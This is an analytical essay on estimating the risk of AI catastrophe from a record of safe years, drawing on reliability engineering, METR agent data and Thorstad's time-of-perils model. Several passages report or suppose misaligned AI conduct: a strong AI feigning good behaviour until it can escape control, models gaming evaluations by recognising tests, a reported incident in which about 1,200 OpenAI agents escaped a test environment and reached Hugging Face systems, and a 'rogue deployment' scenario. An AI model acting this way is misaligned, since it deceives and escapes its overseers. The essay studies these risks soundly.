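The same question has come up in research on AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on tasks of different lengths, with length measured by the time a person needs. Ord's paper on half-lives had suggested that an agent's chance of failing stays the same for every minute of a task. In February 2026 Ord withdrew that suggestion. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's results with a Weibull curve:

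$$S(t) = \exp\left[-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right]$$

The scale $s$ sets how long a task the agent can manage. The shape $\kappa$ is 1 if the hazard is constant, less than 1 if it falls during the task and more than 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord took this as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task.

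But the curve compares different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. Even if every task had its own constant hazard, the average hazard over tasks would still appear to fall, as it did in Proschan's pooled data. Ord's half-life paper mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard within each task, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53. Hamilton's estimates could therefore arise even if no agent became more reliable partway through a task.

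Running an agent on the same task twice can distinguish between the explanations. If the hazard is constant within a task, the agent should succeed in both runs of a one-hour task as often as in one run of a comparable two-hour task, because the total hazard is the same. If the hazard falls during a task, restarting returns the agent to the higher initial hazard, so the single task with the same success rate would be longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, that single task would be shorter than two hours.

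METR's data contain many repeated runs. For the most capable models, Zhao's median estimates of the length of the equivalent single task were about 1.3 hours in the first of two data releases and 1.4 hours in the second. The data did not clearly support a falling hazard for any model, and they pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models in the first release. In the second release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long the tasks would take.

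Mixing can therefore explain the falling curves, and the more direct evidence does not support a real decline. The evidence for a rise is weaker. It holds only if separate runs share nothing but the task, long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones, and a long task behaves like a short one continued. Tasks might also become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people, which would produce the same pattern.

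We can observe each century only once, so a long safe record doesn't by itself show how much of a falling risk estimate reflects a world that has become safer. A forecaster must judge that from other evidence, such as what has changed in the technology.

### A guarantee from one prior probability

Every posterior so far depends on a full prior, so people who disagree about the prior will disagree about the result. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty, and they can't avoid it by relying on the safe record alone, because the record would have to be too long. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the average for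 American drivers, which is about one death per 100 million miles. At the same confidence level, showing that a yearly hazard is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 safe years.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, get a useful answer from much less input. The assessor states only the probability $P$ that the software has no dangerous fault and so will never fail. The calculation uses the worst case for the rest of the prior. In terms of yearly hazards, $P$ is the prior probability that the hazard is zero.

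Suppose $T$ years have passed safely and the question is whether the next $F$ years will. If the hazard is not zero, call it $q$ and let it have any distribution. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a safe future is

$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)\,E[(1-q)^{T+F}]}{P + (1-P)\,E[(1-q)^{T}]}$$

The first step is to show that the worst distribution puts all its weight on a single hazard. Write $Y$ for $(1-q)^T$, the chance of the safe past at hazard $q$, and $r$ for $F/T$, the length of the future relative to the past. Then $(1-q)^{T+F}$ is $Y^{1+r}$, which is a convex function of $Y$, so Jensen's inequality gives

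$$E[Y^{1+r}] \ge (E[Y])^{1+r}$$

Replacing the whole distribution with one hazard that has the same average $Y$ leaves the denominator of $R$ as it was and can only lower the numerator. If $x$ is the chance of the safe past at that single hazard, the formula becomes

$$R(x) = \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+r}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

The second step is to find the worst $x$. If $x$ is close to 1, the hazard is tiny and the future is almost certainly safe. If $x$ is close to 0, the hazard is so large that the safe past has practically ruled it out. The lowest $R$ lies between, where the derivative is zero:

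$$R_{\min} = (1+r)\,x^r, \quad\text{where}\quad r(1-P)\,x^{1+r} + (1+r)P\,x^r = P$$

For a future as long as the past, $r$ is 1 and the equation is a quadratic, with the solution

$$R_{\min} = \frac{2\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

Strigini and Povyakalo apply this bound to a safety-critical system in a new car model. If the assessor starts with a 50 percent probability ($P$) that the system is free of dangerous faults, and the cars run for a year without a failure, the chance that they run for another year without one is at least 83 percent.

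Bishop and colleagues work through a case with 90 percent prior confidence and a future five times as long as the past. Here $r$ is 5, the worst $x$ is about 0.69, and the guaranteed chance is 94 percent. If the past is 20 safe years, the future is the next century and the worst hazard is 1.8 percent a year. At that rate, a catastrophe would probably not happen in the first 20 years but probably would in the next hundred.

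| Prior probability that the hazard is zero | Guarantee for a future as long as the past | Guarantee for a future five times as long | Guarantee for an unlimited future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 48% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 65% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The safe record accounts for most of each guarantee in the first column and none of those in the last. For a future much longer than the past, the guarantee depends on what the assessor believed before the record began.

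An assessor can easily be wrong to believe that a system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose developers built and checked its control system at great expense, yet the first version was certain to destroy the rocket. They also don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a self-driving car for public roads is free of faults, partly because such cars rely on machine learning. Similarly, few forecasters would put much probability on the yearly risk of AI catastrophe being exactly zero.

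Strigini and Povyakalo allow for this by replacing the zero with a hazard close to it. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent probability to a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, as in case B, but has no idea what the hazard is otherwise. After one safe century, the chance of surviving a second is at least 75 percent. In case B it is 89 percent, because the alternative hazard is 3.9 percent a year, which a safe century nearly rules out. The 75 percent minimum comes from an alternative of about 1 percent a year, which a safe century makes less unlikely than 3.9 percent.

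A prior that sounds pessimistic can thus lead to an optimistic forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives 50 percent probability to a zero hazard and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average hazard, if there is any, is 50 percent a year. After a safe century, the forecaster gives a 99.5 percent chance of another, although the worst case guarantees only 83 percent. Strigini and Povyakalo call this prior's apparent caution deceptive.

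The guarantee no longer holds after a single failure, because the hazard then cannot be zero and in the worst case is very high. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength of the method, since engineers withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the cause.

### When use grows, the guarantee runs out sooner

The formula measures exposure, which can be counted in years only if it is steady. Bishop and colleagues study a fleet of self-driving cars, where the danger depends on how much the cars drive. If the number of cars is constant and the guarantee covers five times the past exposure, then after one safe year it covers the next five years.

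If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the number on the road grows in proportion to time, and the total amount of driving grows with its square. After $t$ safe years, the guarantee lasts until the total reaches six times what it was, the original amount plus five times as much again. If that takes $h$ more years, then

$$(t+h)^2 = 6t^2, \quad\text{so}\quad h = (\sqrt{6}-1)\,t \approx 1.45\,t$$

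After one safe year, the guarantee now covers less than another year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens that period further. After five years of steady growth, the guarantee covers 7.2 more years, but this falls to 5.8 if the manufacturer then doubles production and to 4.5 if it quadruples production. Bishop and colleagues suggest using such figures to decide how fast a fleet may grow, for instance by raising production in two stages.

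Growth by a constant percentage is worse, because a longer safe record then doesn't lengthen the guarantee. If use doubles every year, total use to date also doubles every year and reaches six times its present level in about 2.6 years, whether there have been three safe years or thirty. So to the extent that the danger from AI comes from the amount of use, a long record of light use covers only a short period of heavy use. For a danger that comes with each new generation of models, the record should be measured in generations.

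### The cost of not trusting a uniform prior

The worst-case method can require far more evidence than an ordinary prior does. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured the difference for software that acts only on demand, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They started from the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, under which 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for a 99 percent chance that the software will handle the next 46, or a 90 percent chance that it will handle the next 500.

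They then kept only part of the uniform prior. It gives a probability of one in a million to failure rates below one in a million, about one in ten thousand to rates between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and the remaining 99.99 percent to higher rates. The worst-case prior had to match those three probabilities, but each could be distributed in any way within its range. The software now needed 46,861 demands without a failure to reach the same 99 percent chance of no failure in the next 46. It needed 49,322 to reach a 90 percent chance of no failure in the next 500.

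The tenfold increase comes from the highest range. The uniform prior spreads its 99.99 percent probability evenly over failure rates up to 1, so most of it sits on rates that a few dozen successful demands would refute. For the first claim, the worst-case prior puts all of that probability on a rate of about 1 in 4,200, which takes tens of thousands of successes to make improbable. Both priors give the software the same chance of being excellent and differ only in how bad it is otherwise.

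Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The prior that gives the lowest chance of handling the next 46 demands is not the one that gives the lowest chance of handling the next 500. The same applies to surviving different numbers of years. Suppose a prior gives even odds that the hazard is zero, and 20 years then pass safely. The nonzero hazard that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next ten years is about 5 percent a year, but for surviving the next thousand it is only about 0.46 percent a year.

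## When a safe year says little about the next

In case B, where the hazard is either 0.1 or 3.9 percent a year, a safe century lowers the expected hazard from 2 percent to 0.18 percent. That result assumes each year is an independent test of the same hazard. But AI systems change from year to year, the early ones may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, and some of the tests they pass may repeat one another. A count of safe years also leaves out accidents that nearly became catastrophes.

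### Weak systems and strong ones

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety with AIs too weak to take over is little evidence that AIs strong enough to do so will be safe. In their view, developers can correct mistakes only while the systems are weak, so their methods have to work the first time they are used on strong ones, when a failure would be final. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

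A strong AI also has options that a weak one lacks, such as escaping its developers' control, so its behaviour while it was weak doesn't show how it would use them. An AI with aims of its own would even have a reason to behave well while misbehaviour was likely to fail. It would then produce the same safe years as a weak AI that shares its developers' aims.

People who expect gradual development reply that many intermediate systems will come between the weak and the strong. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which answers an earlier version of the argument, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but argues that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before it. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, a flaw in the alignment method should first cause small failures that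 people can survive and study. Several generations without such failures would then be real evidence about the next.

The disagreement is about whether flaws that would be fatal in a strong system appear in milder form in weaker ones. A tendency to cheat on tasks probably would, but deliberately waiting for a good chance to act might not, unless some systems misjudged their chances and acted too early.

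A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let $c$ be the probability that the next generation has the same hazard as the earlier ones, and suppose that otherwise its hazard is a new draw from the original prior. If $\bar p_{\text{old}}$ is the expected hazard after the safe record and $\bar p_{\text{prior}}$ is the expected hazard before it, the expected hazard for the new generation is

$$c\,\bar p_{\text{old}} + (1-c)\,\bar p_{\text{prior}}$$

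After a safe century in case B, this is 0.36 percent if $c$ is 90 percent and 1.1 percent if $c$ is 50 percent. With $c$ at 50 percent, even an endless safe record could not lower it below 1.05 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would put $c$ near zero for the step to superintelligence and replace the 2 percent with a much higher figure.

### What engineers carry over to a changed system

Engineers have to decide how much a safe record counts after they change a product or start using it somewhere new. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the safety standard IEC 61508 counts operating experience only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less than before.

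How much we can learn about a new system from a safe year with the old one depends on why we think the new one is at least as safe. If engineers add an independent monitor that can shut a system down, the improved system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. If they test a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in use, it should fail less often in use than in the tests. The argument is weaker for a new design from a better development process, because a better process can still produce an unusually bad product.

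The strongest of these arguments applies to adding a monitor to an existing AI model. At most the weakest applies to a new generation of models, because it is newly trained and can do things the previous generation could not.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of a mild change in conditions. A self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know whether it is safe enough for spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of driving in the colder months and 9 percent in the warmer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer months. Before any driving, the assessor is also 80 percent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 situations. The assessor wants to support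 a weaker claim, that it fails in at most one in 1,000.

After 200 trials without a failure in the new season, the assessor can have at least 84.4 percent confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old season raises this only to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more failure-free trials from the new season would. Further old trials raise confidence less and less, because they can't remove the assessor's doubt about how the two seasons compare.

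In this example only the season changes, while the car and its software stay the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. AI developers change the system and its conditions of use together, and the conditions usually become less favourable because developers give more capable models harder tasks and more access. An assessor would need a separate reason to be 90 percent confident that the next model is no more dangerous than the last.

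### Counting by year or by capability

The yearly risk could rise even if each step of progress stayed equally dangerous, because a year might contain more steps than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of progress at one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other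 developers.

The three years to October 2026 therefore contain about four years of progress at the old pace. If the danger depends on how long AI systems operate, the forecaster has three safe years of evidence. If it comes with each advance in capability, as a transition risk does, the forecaster has the equivalent of about four safe years at the old pace.

The next year also contains about twice as much progress, so the larger count does not necessarily make it safer. Suppose the hazards in case B apply to each unit of progress instead of each year. Ten safe units lower the expected hazard from 2 to 1.64 percent per unit. If the next year then brings two units, its risk is 3.2 percent, above the first year's 2 percent even though nothing has gone wrong. It would take about 30 safe units, instead of ten, to bring the risk of a two-unit year down to 2 percent.

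According to NDTV, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, made a similar point about METR's findings. He said that the speed of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not match progress in the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Two equal gains on a benchmark can add very different amounts of risk if one of them first makes a takeover possible.

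### Years in which nothing could have happened

A year in which no AI system could have caused the catastrophe provides almost no evidence about how dangerous a capable system would be, just as a year in which a power station is shut down provides no evidence about how safely it runs.

We can quantify this with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another. For case B, suppose the two hazards apply only in years when some AI system is capable of causing the catastrophe. A safe year with such a system has a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.961, or 1.04, in favour of the low hazard. If no system was capable, a safe year was certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

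Forecasters may be unsure whether a past year was dangerous. If the probability that it was is $d$, the ratio for one safe year is

$$\frac{1-0.001d}{1-0.039d}$$

At $d=0.1$ this is about 1.004, so about ten such years provide as much evidence as one year that was certainly dangerous.

That calculation treats each year's danger as a separate question. More plausibly, the same fact settles it for many years, because the early systems were either all capable of causing a catastrophe or all too weak. The ratio for $n$ safe years is then

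$$\frac{1-d+d\,(0.999)^n}{1-d+d\,(0.961)^n}$$

With $d=0.1$, a safe century gives a ratio of only 1.10, compared with 48 for a century that was certainly dangerous. The ratio can never exceed $1/(1-d)$, or 1.11, because there is a 90 percent chance that the century had no capable system and would have been safe regardless. If a capable system then arrived, the expected hazard would be 1.91 percent, not the 0.18 percent expected after a safe century that was certainly dangerous.

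For AI takeover, evidence about when the danger began comes mostly from 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge, though this falls far short of taking control of the world. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

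So a forecaster could reasonably treat the years before 2026 as almost no evidence about takeover, and 2026 as only a little. Models also change within a year. Anthropic finished training three more internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so an assessment of the July models may not describe the company's risk in December.

A low risk can mean that the models were unable to cause a catastrophe, or that they were able to but unlikely to. A safe period provides much evidence about how stronger models will behave only in the second case. The date from which safe years count as evidence also depends on the type of catastrophe. AI might help people make a biological weapon well before it could take over by itself, in which case more of the past years would count as evidence about the risk of biological weapons.

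### A thousand copies of one test

If the outcome of one year decided the outcome of the next, a second safe year would add nothing to the first.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem for safety-critical software. In their model, the software fails on a given run with probability $x$, and after a failure it fails again on the next run with probability $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the runs are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster, for example because a car drives into conditions it can't handle. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is

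$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the runs are independent, this becomes $(1-x)^n$, which shrinks as testing continues. If $\lambda$ is 1, it stays at $1-x$ no matter how many tests are run, because the first result determines all the others.

A long run of successes can then start to look suspicious. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the software is good and fails once in 100,000 runs, a 20 percent chance that it is bad and fails slightly more than once in 10,000, and a 5 percent chance that it is equally bad and its tests are all copies of one another.

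| Tests passed without a failure | Probability that the software is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |

At first, the successes mostly make it less likely that the software is bad and the tests are independent. But even good software has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300,000 independent tests in a row, while copied tests almost always pass together. A perfect record that long is therefore better explained by something wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be too easy to be representative, or that the procedure for checking the results may miss failures.

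In their worst-case analysis, if the software is sure to have some faults, any prior probability of positively correlated runs eventually undermines confidence in this way. The result is different if the software might be perfect, since perfect software also passes every test. If an assessor gives a nuclear protection system a 70 percent chance of being free of faults and a 10 percent chance of having positively correlated runs, confidence levels off at about 87.5 percent, because more testing can't distinguish a perfect system from a faulty one whose later tests repeat the first result.

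A few isolated failures can therefore be more reassuring than none, because they show that test results can vary and that someone notices when they do. Salako and Zhao find that after such failures, a long enough run of successes can bring confidence close to certainty, which a flawless record could not do. But each additional failure requires much more testing.

The world's record of avoiding AI catastrophe won't become long enough for its flawlessness to be suspicious in this way, since a safe century is likely even at a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent. The effect matters more for evaluations, which developers can run millions of times. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, a thousand passes are no more evidence of safety than one. Similarly, if three companies copy the same alignment method and it works either everywhere or nowhere, a safe month at all three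 provides closer to one month of evidence than three. A monitor that never reports a problem in ten million sessions with AI agents should worry its operators more than one that reports a few.

### When a near miss should raise the estimate

Nobody can learn from an isolated terminal catastrophe, so evidence about failures has to come from less severe events. OpenAI (2026) described such an event in July. During an internal test of hacking ability, a combination of OpenAI models, including one more capable than any it had released, got out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test.

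OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests and left out its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were focused narrowly on solving the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI's security team also noticed it.

A record of safe years would include 2026 despite the incident. We can account for the incident by splitting the hazard into the yearly rate of dangerous incidents, $r$, and the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, $f$. If both are small, the yearly hazard is about $r \times f$. An incident that ends without catastrophe is evidence that $r$ is higher than expected, but it can also be evidence that $f$ is lower, because something stopped it.

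Suppose a forecaster expects 0.1 incidents a year, with an exponential prior over $r$. The forecaster also expects one incident in five to become a catastrophe, with a beta prior over $f$ that has $a=1$ and $b=4$. The expected hazard is then 2 percent a year. The table shows the expected hazard after one more year.

| What the year brings | Expected rate of incidents | Expected chance that one becomes a catastrophe | Expected hazard |
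|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.091 | 20% | 1.8% |
| One incident, stopped by a barrier that would also stop a catastrophe | 0.182 | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| One incident that never tested such a barrier | 0.182 | 20% | 3.6% |
| One incident, stopped by such a barrier, when the rate was already known to be 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.7% | 1.7% |

A near miss should raise the estimate of yearly risk if it shows that dangerous incidents are more common than the forecaster believed, unless it gives even stronger evidence that the remaining defences work. If the forecaster already knew how often such incidents happen, an incident that the defences stop should lower the estimate.

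The Hugging Face incident looks closest to the third row. Security teams stopped models that wanted test answers, which is weak evidence that they could stop a model that was trying to take control and avoid detection. But the incident is less informative about how often similar incidents would happen in ordinary use, because the safeguards were off.

The incident also should not have surprised everyone equally. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forecasters who had taken these into account had less reason to raise their risk estimate in July than those who had assumed that agents could not escape test environments.

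An independent investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together in the incident, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure that another warning would come in time. If incidents are becoming more serious, both $r$ and $f$ may be rising, and a forecaster who averages over past years will underestimate them.

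An incident can also change the hazard itself. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring in response to the incident. If these measures work, the hazard may now be lower than it was before, even if the incident showed that it had been higher than people thought.

Learning from near misses also requires good records. The investigators had too much data to check by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A test has the same weakness when its checking procedure misses failures.

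The type of failure matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. A record that counts failures without distinguishing the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. A single total for AI incidents has the same defect, because a model faking its results is evidence of a different danger than a model escaping its test environment. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

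### Whether survivors see a biased past

All of these calculations assume that we could have observed something other than survival. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) question this assumption for some risks. However dangerous their world is, observers will never find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing. The paper concludes that historical records lead people to underestimate the rate of events such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

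A version of its simplest model shows how. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and that observers still arise afterwards with probability $Q$. Among the worlds that end up with observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is 50 percent and $Q$ is 10 percent, the share is only 9 percent. Anyone who took it as an estimate of $P$ would understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. For a terminal catastrophe, $Q$ is zero, so nobody finds one in their past.

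If the argument held in case B, the safe century would be no evidence about the hazard. If every observer is certain to find a safe century behind them, that observation has a probability of 1 under both hazards, so the expected hazard stays at 2 percent.

Critics reply that an observation can be informative even if we could not have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed being shot dead, but still has good reason to think the marksmen meant to miss. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that our inability to find such catastrophes in our past does not bias estimates of risk the way survivorship bias does.

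Suppose $P$ is either 50 or 5 percent, and $Q$ is still 10 percent. A past without a catastrophe has a probability of 50 percent under the first hypothesis and 95 percent under the second, so it favours the lower risk by a ratio of 1.9. Someone who takes the existence of observers for granted must divide each probability by the chance that observers exist, which is 55 or 95.5 percent, and this reduces the ratio to 1.09. Both calculations are valid, but they rest on different views of whether our existence is evidence.

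For natural risks, independent evidence can make this choice matter less. Craters on the Moon, for instance, record impacts that no human observer had to survive. The bound of 1 in 870,000 a year on natural extinction risk comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect their results. Their results also agree with the extinction rates of mammals.

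The argument is much weaker for a risk that began while the observers were already alive. Someone who holds the beliefs of case B in 2026 exists whether the hazard is high or low, so their existence isn't evidence for either. They can calculate in advance that ten safe years should raise the probability of the low hazard from 50 to 60 percent. If they are alive in 2036 and no catastrophe has happened, they have learned exactly what they assumed in that calculation. Going back to 50 percent would mean abandoning that calculation although nothing unexpected had happened.

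People born after 2026 are a harder case, because an early catastrophe would have prevented their existence. But they can read the same forecasts and record as their parents, and it would be strange if two people who share that information disagreed about next year's risk because of their ages.

So survivor bias gives little reason to ignore safe years of AI development. A more common mistake is to count them twice. Suppose a forecaster chose a yearly risk of 2 percent in 2026 after seeing that earlier AI systems had caused no terminal catastrophe. That estimate already takes those safe years into account, so the forecaster can't use them again to lower it.

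## What this does to the time-of-perils argument

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses models to argue that high risk usually makes safety work less valuable, unless humanity is in a time of perils. One might expect the opposite, because if humanity could last for millions of years, preventing a catastrophe now might save all of that future. The models treat the risk as known, so lasting uncertainty about it might seem to undermine them.

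### Why high risk need not make safety more valuable

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord, which he calls the Simple Model. It measures time in centuries. Each century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, each carries the same risk $r$ of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \cdots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

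The future is worth 4 centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. A 20 percent risk is close to published estimates. Ord's estimate is 1 in 6 for the next century, and attendees at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks gave a median of 19 percent for extinction by 2100.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ but can't affect later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gains $v$ for the century itself and can expect $v(1-r)/r$ from later ones, which adds up to $v/r$. The cut raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$, so it is worth

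$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter on average. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only $v$, the value of one century, which is a great deal but far from astronomical.

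Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions one at a time, and in each case reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is higher. If an action removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2 percent as at 20 percent. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth $50v$ at a risk of 0.2 percent but only $0.5v$ at 20 percent. Even an action that cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century would be worth only $0.56v$ if the risk started at 20 percent.

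### What a time of perils adds

The result changes if the risk is high now and will later fall. Suppose it is $r$ for $N$ centuries and a much lower $r_l$ in every century after that. Let $V_{\text{safe}}$ be the value of a future that begins at the lower risk, which is $v(1-r_l)/r_l$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

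The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can't exceed $v$. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, times the value of the safe future that follows. The table gives Thorstad's figures for a 10 percent cut when the present risk is 20 percent a century.

| Risk per century after the time of perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
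|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

A long dangerous period undermines the result because humanity probably won't survive it. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

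Thorstad concludes that someone who believes the risk is high must also believe in a time of perils to hold that reducing the risk has astronomical value. At least, he sees no other clearly workable route. For the argument to work, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk very low.

### The worlds that survive

A reader objected online that a constant risk per century is implausible. The risk in the 80th century matters only if humanity has survived the first 79. Most worlds that survive that long had a risk below 10 percent per century all along, rather than a 10 percent risk and extraordinary luck, so their risk in the 80th century is probably low too.

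The reader compared this with forecasting a basketball season. If a forecaster expects a team to win 30 percent of its games and it wins more than half, the most likely explanation is that the team was better than the forecaster thought. A model that treats every game as an independent 30 percent chance rules out this explanation. The reader calculated that such a model would have given 3 of the 30 teams in that year's NBA less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning as many games as they did.

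The objection is right about survival. Suppose the risk is either 0.1 or 39.9 percent a century, with equal probability, and never changes. The average risk is 20 percent, as in the pessimist's version of the Simple Model. The expected future is 999 centuries at the lower risk and 1.5 at the higher one, an average of about 500, compared with 4 when the risk is known to be 20 percent.

The expected risk also falls, because safe centuries are evidence for the lower risk. It drops from 20 percent to 15 percent after one safe century and to 0.35 percent after ten. The actual risk does not fall in either of the two possible worlds, even though a graph of the expected risk would look just like a time of perils.

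### Which worlds a safer century would save

Removing all of this century's risk is worth $v$ in either world, and therefore $v$ on average, exactly as when the risk is known to be 20 percent. In the low-risk world, it raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.1 percentage points, and a world that survives can expect 1,000 centuries, counting this one, so the gain is $0.001 \times 1{,}000v$, or $v$. In the high-risk world, it raises the chance by 39.9 points, but a world that survives can expect only about 2.5 centuries, so the gain is again $v$.

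Eliminating this century's 20 percent risk of extinction would add about $v$ in expected value. The worlds it would save are those that would otherwise have ended, and 99.75 percent of them are high-risk. Their average future is worth about $5v$, and 20 percent of that is $v$. An easy mistake is to multiply the 20 percent by $625v$, the expected value of the future if humanity survives the century, which gives $125v$. The $625v$ is the average for worlds that would have survived anyway, and 62 percent of those are low-risk.

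One participant in the online discussion, crediting a friend, described this mistake as borrowing. A careless calculation combines the large reduction in risk from worlds that are permanently in danger with the long future of different worlds that were never in danger. The true value can therefore be much smaller than the calculated one.

A general formula covers all such cases. Let $r_1$ be this century's risk and $G$ the value of this century and everything after it, provided humanity survives this century. If both are uncertain, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

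$$f\,E[r_1 G] = f\left(E[r_1]\,E[G] + \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, G)\right)$$

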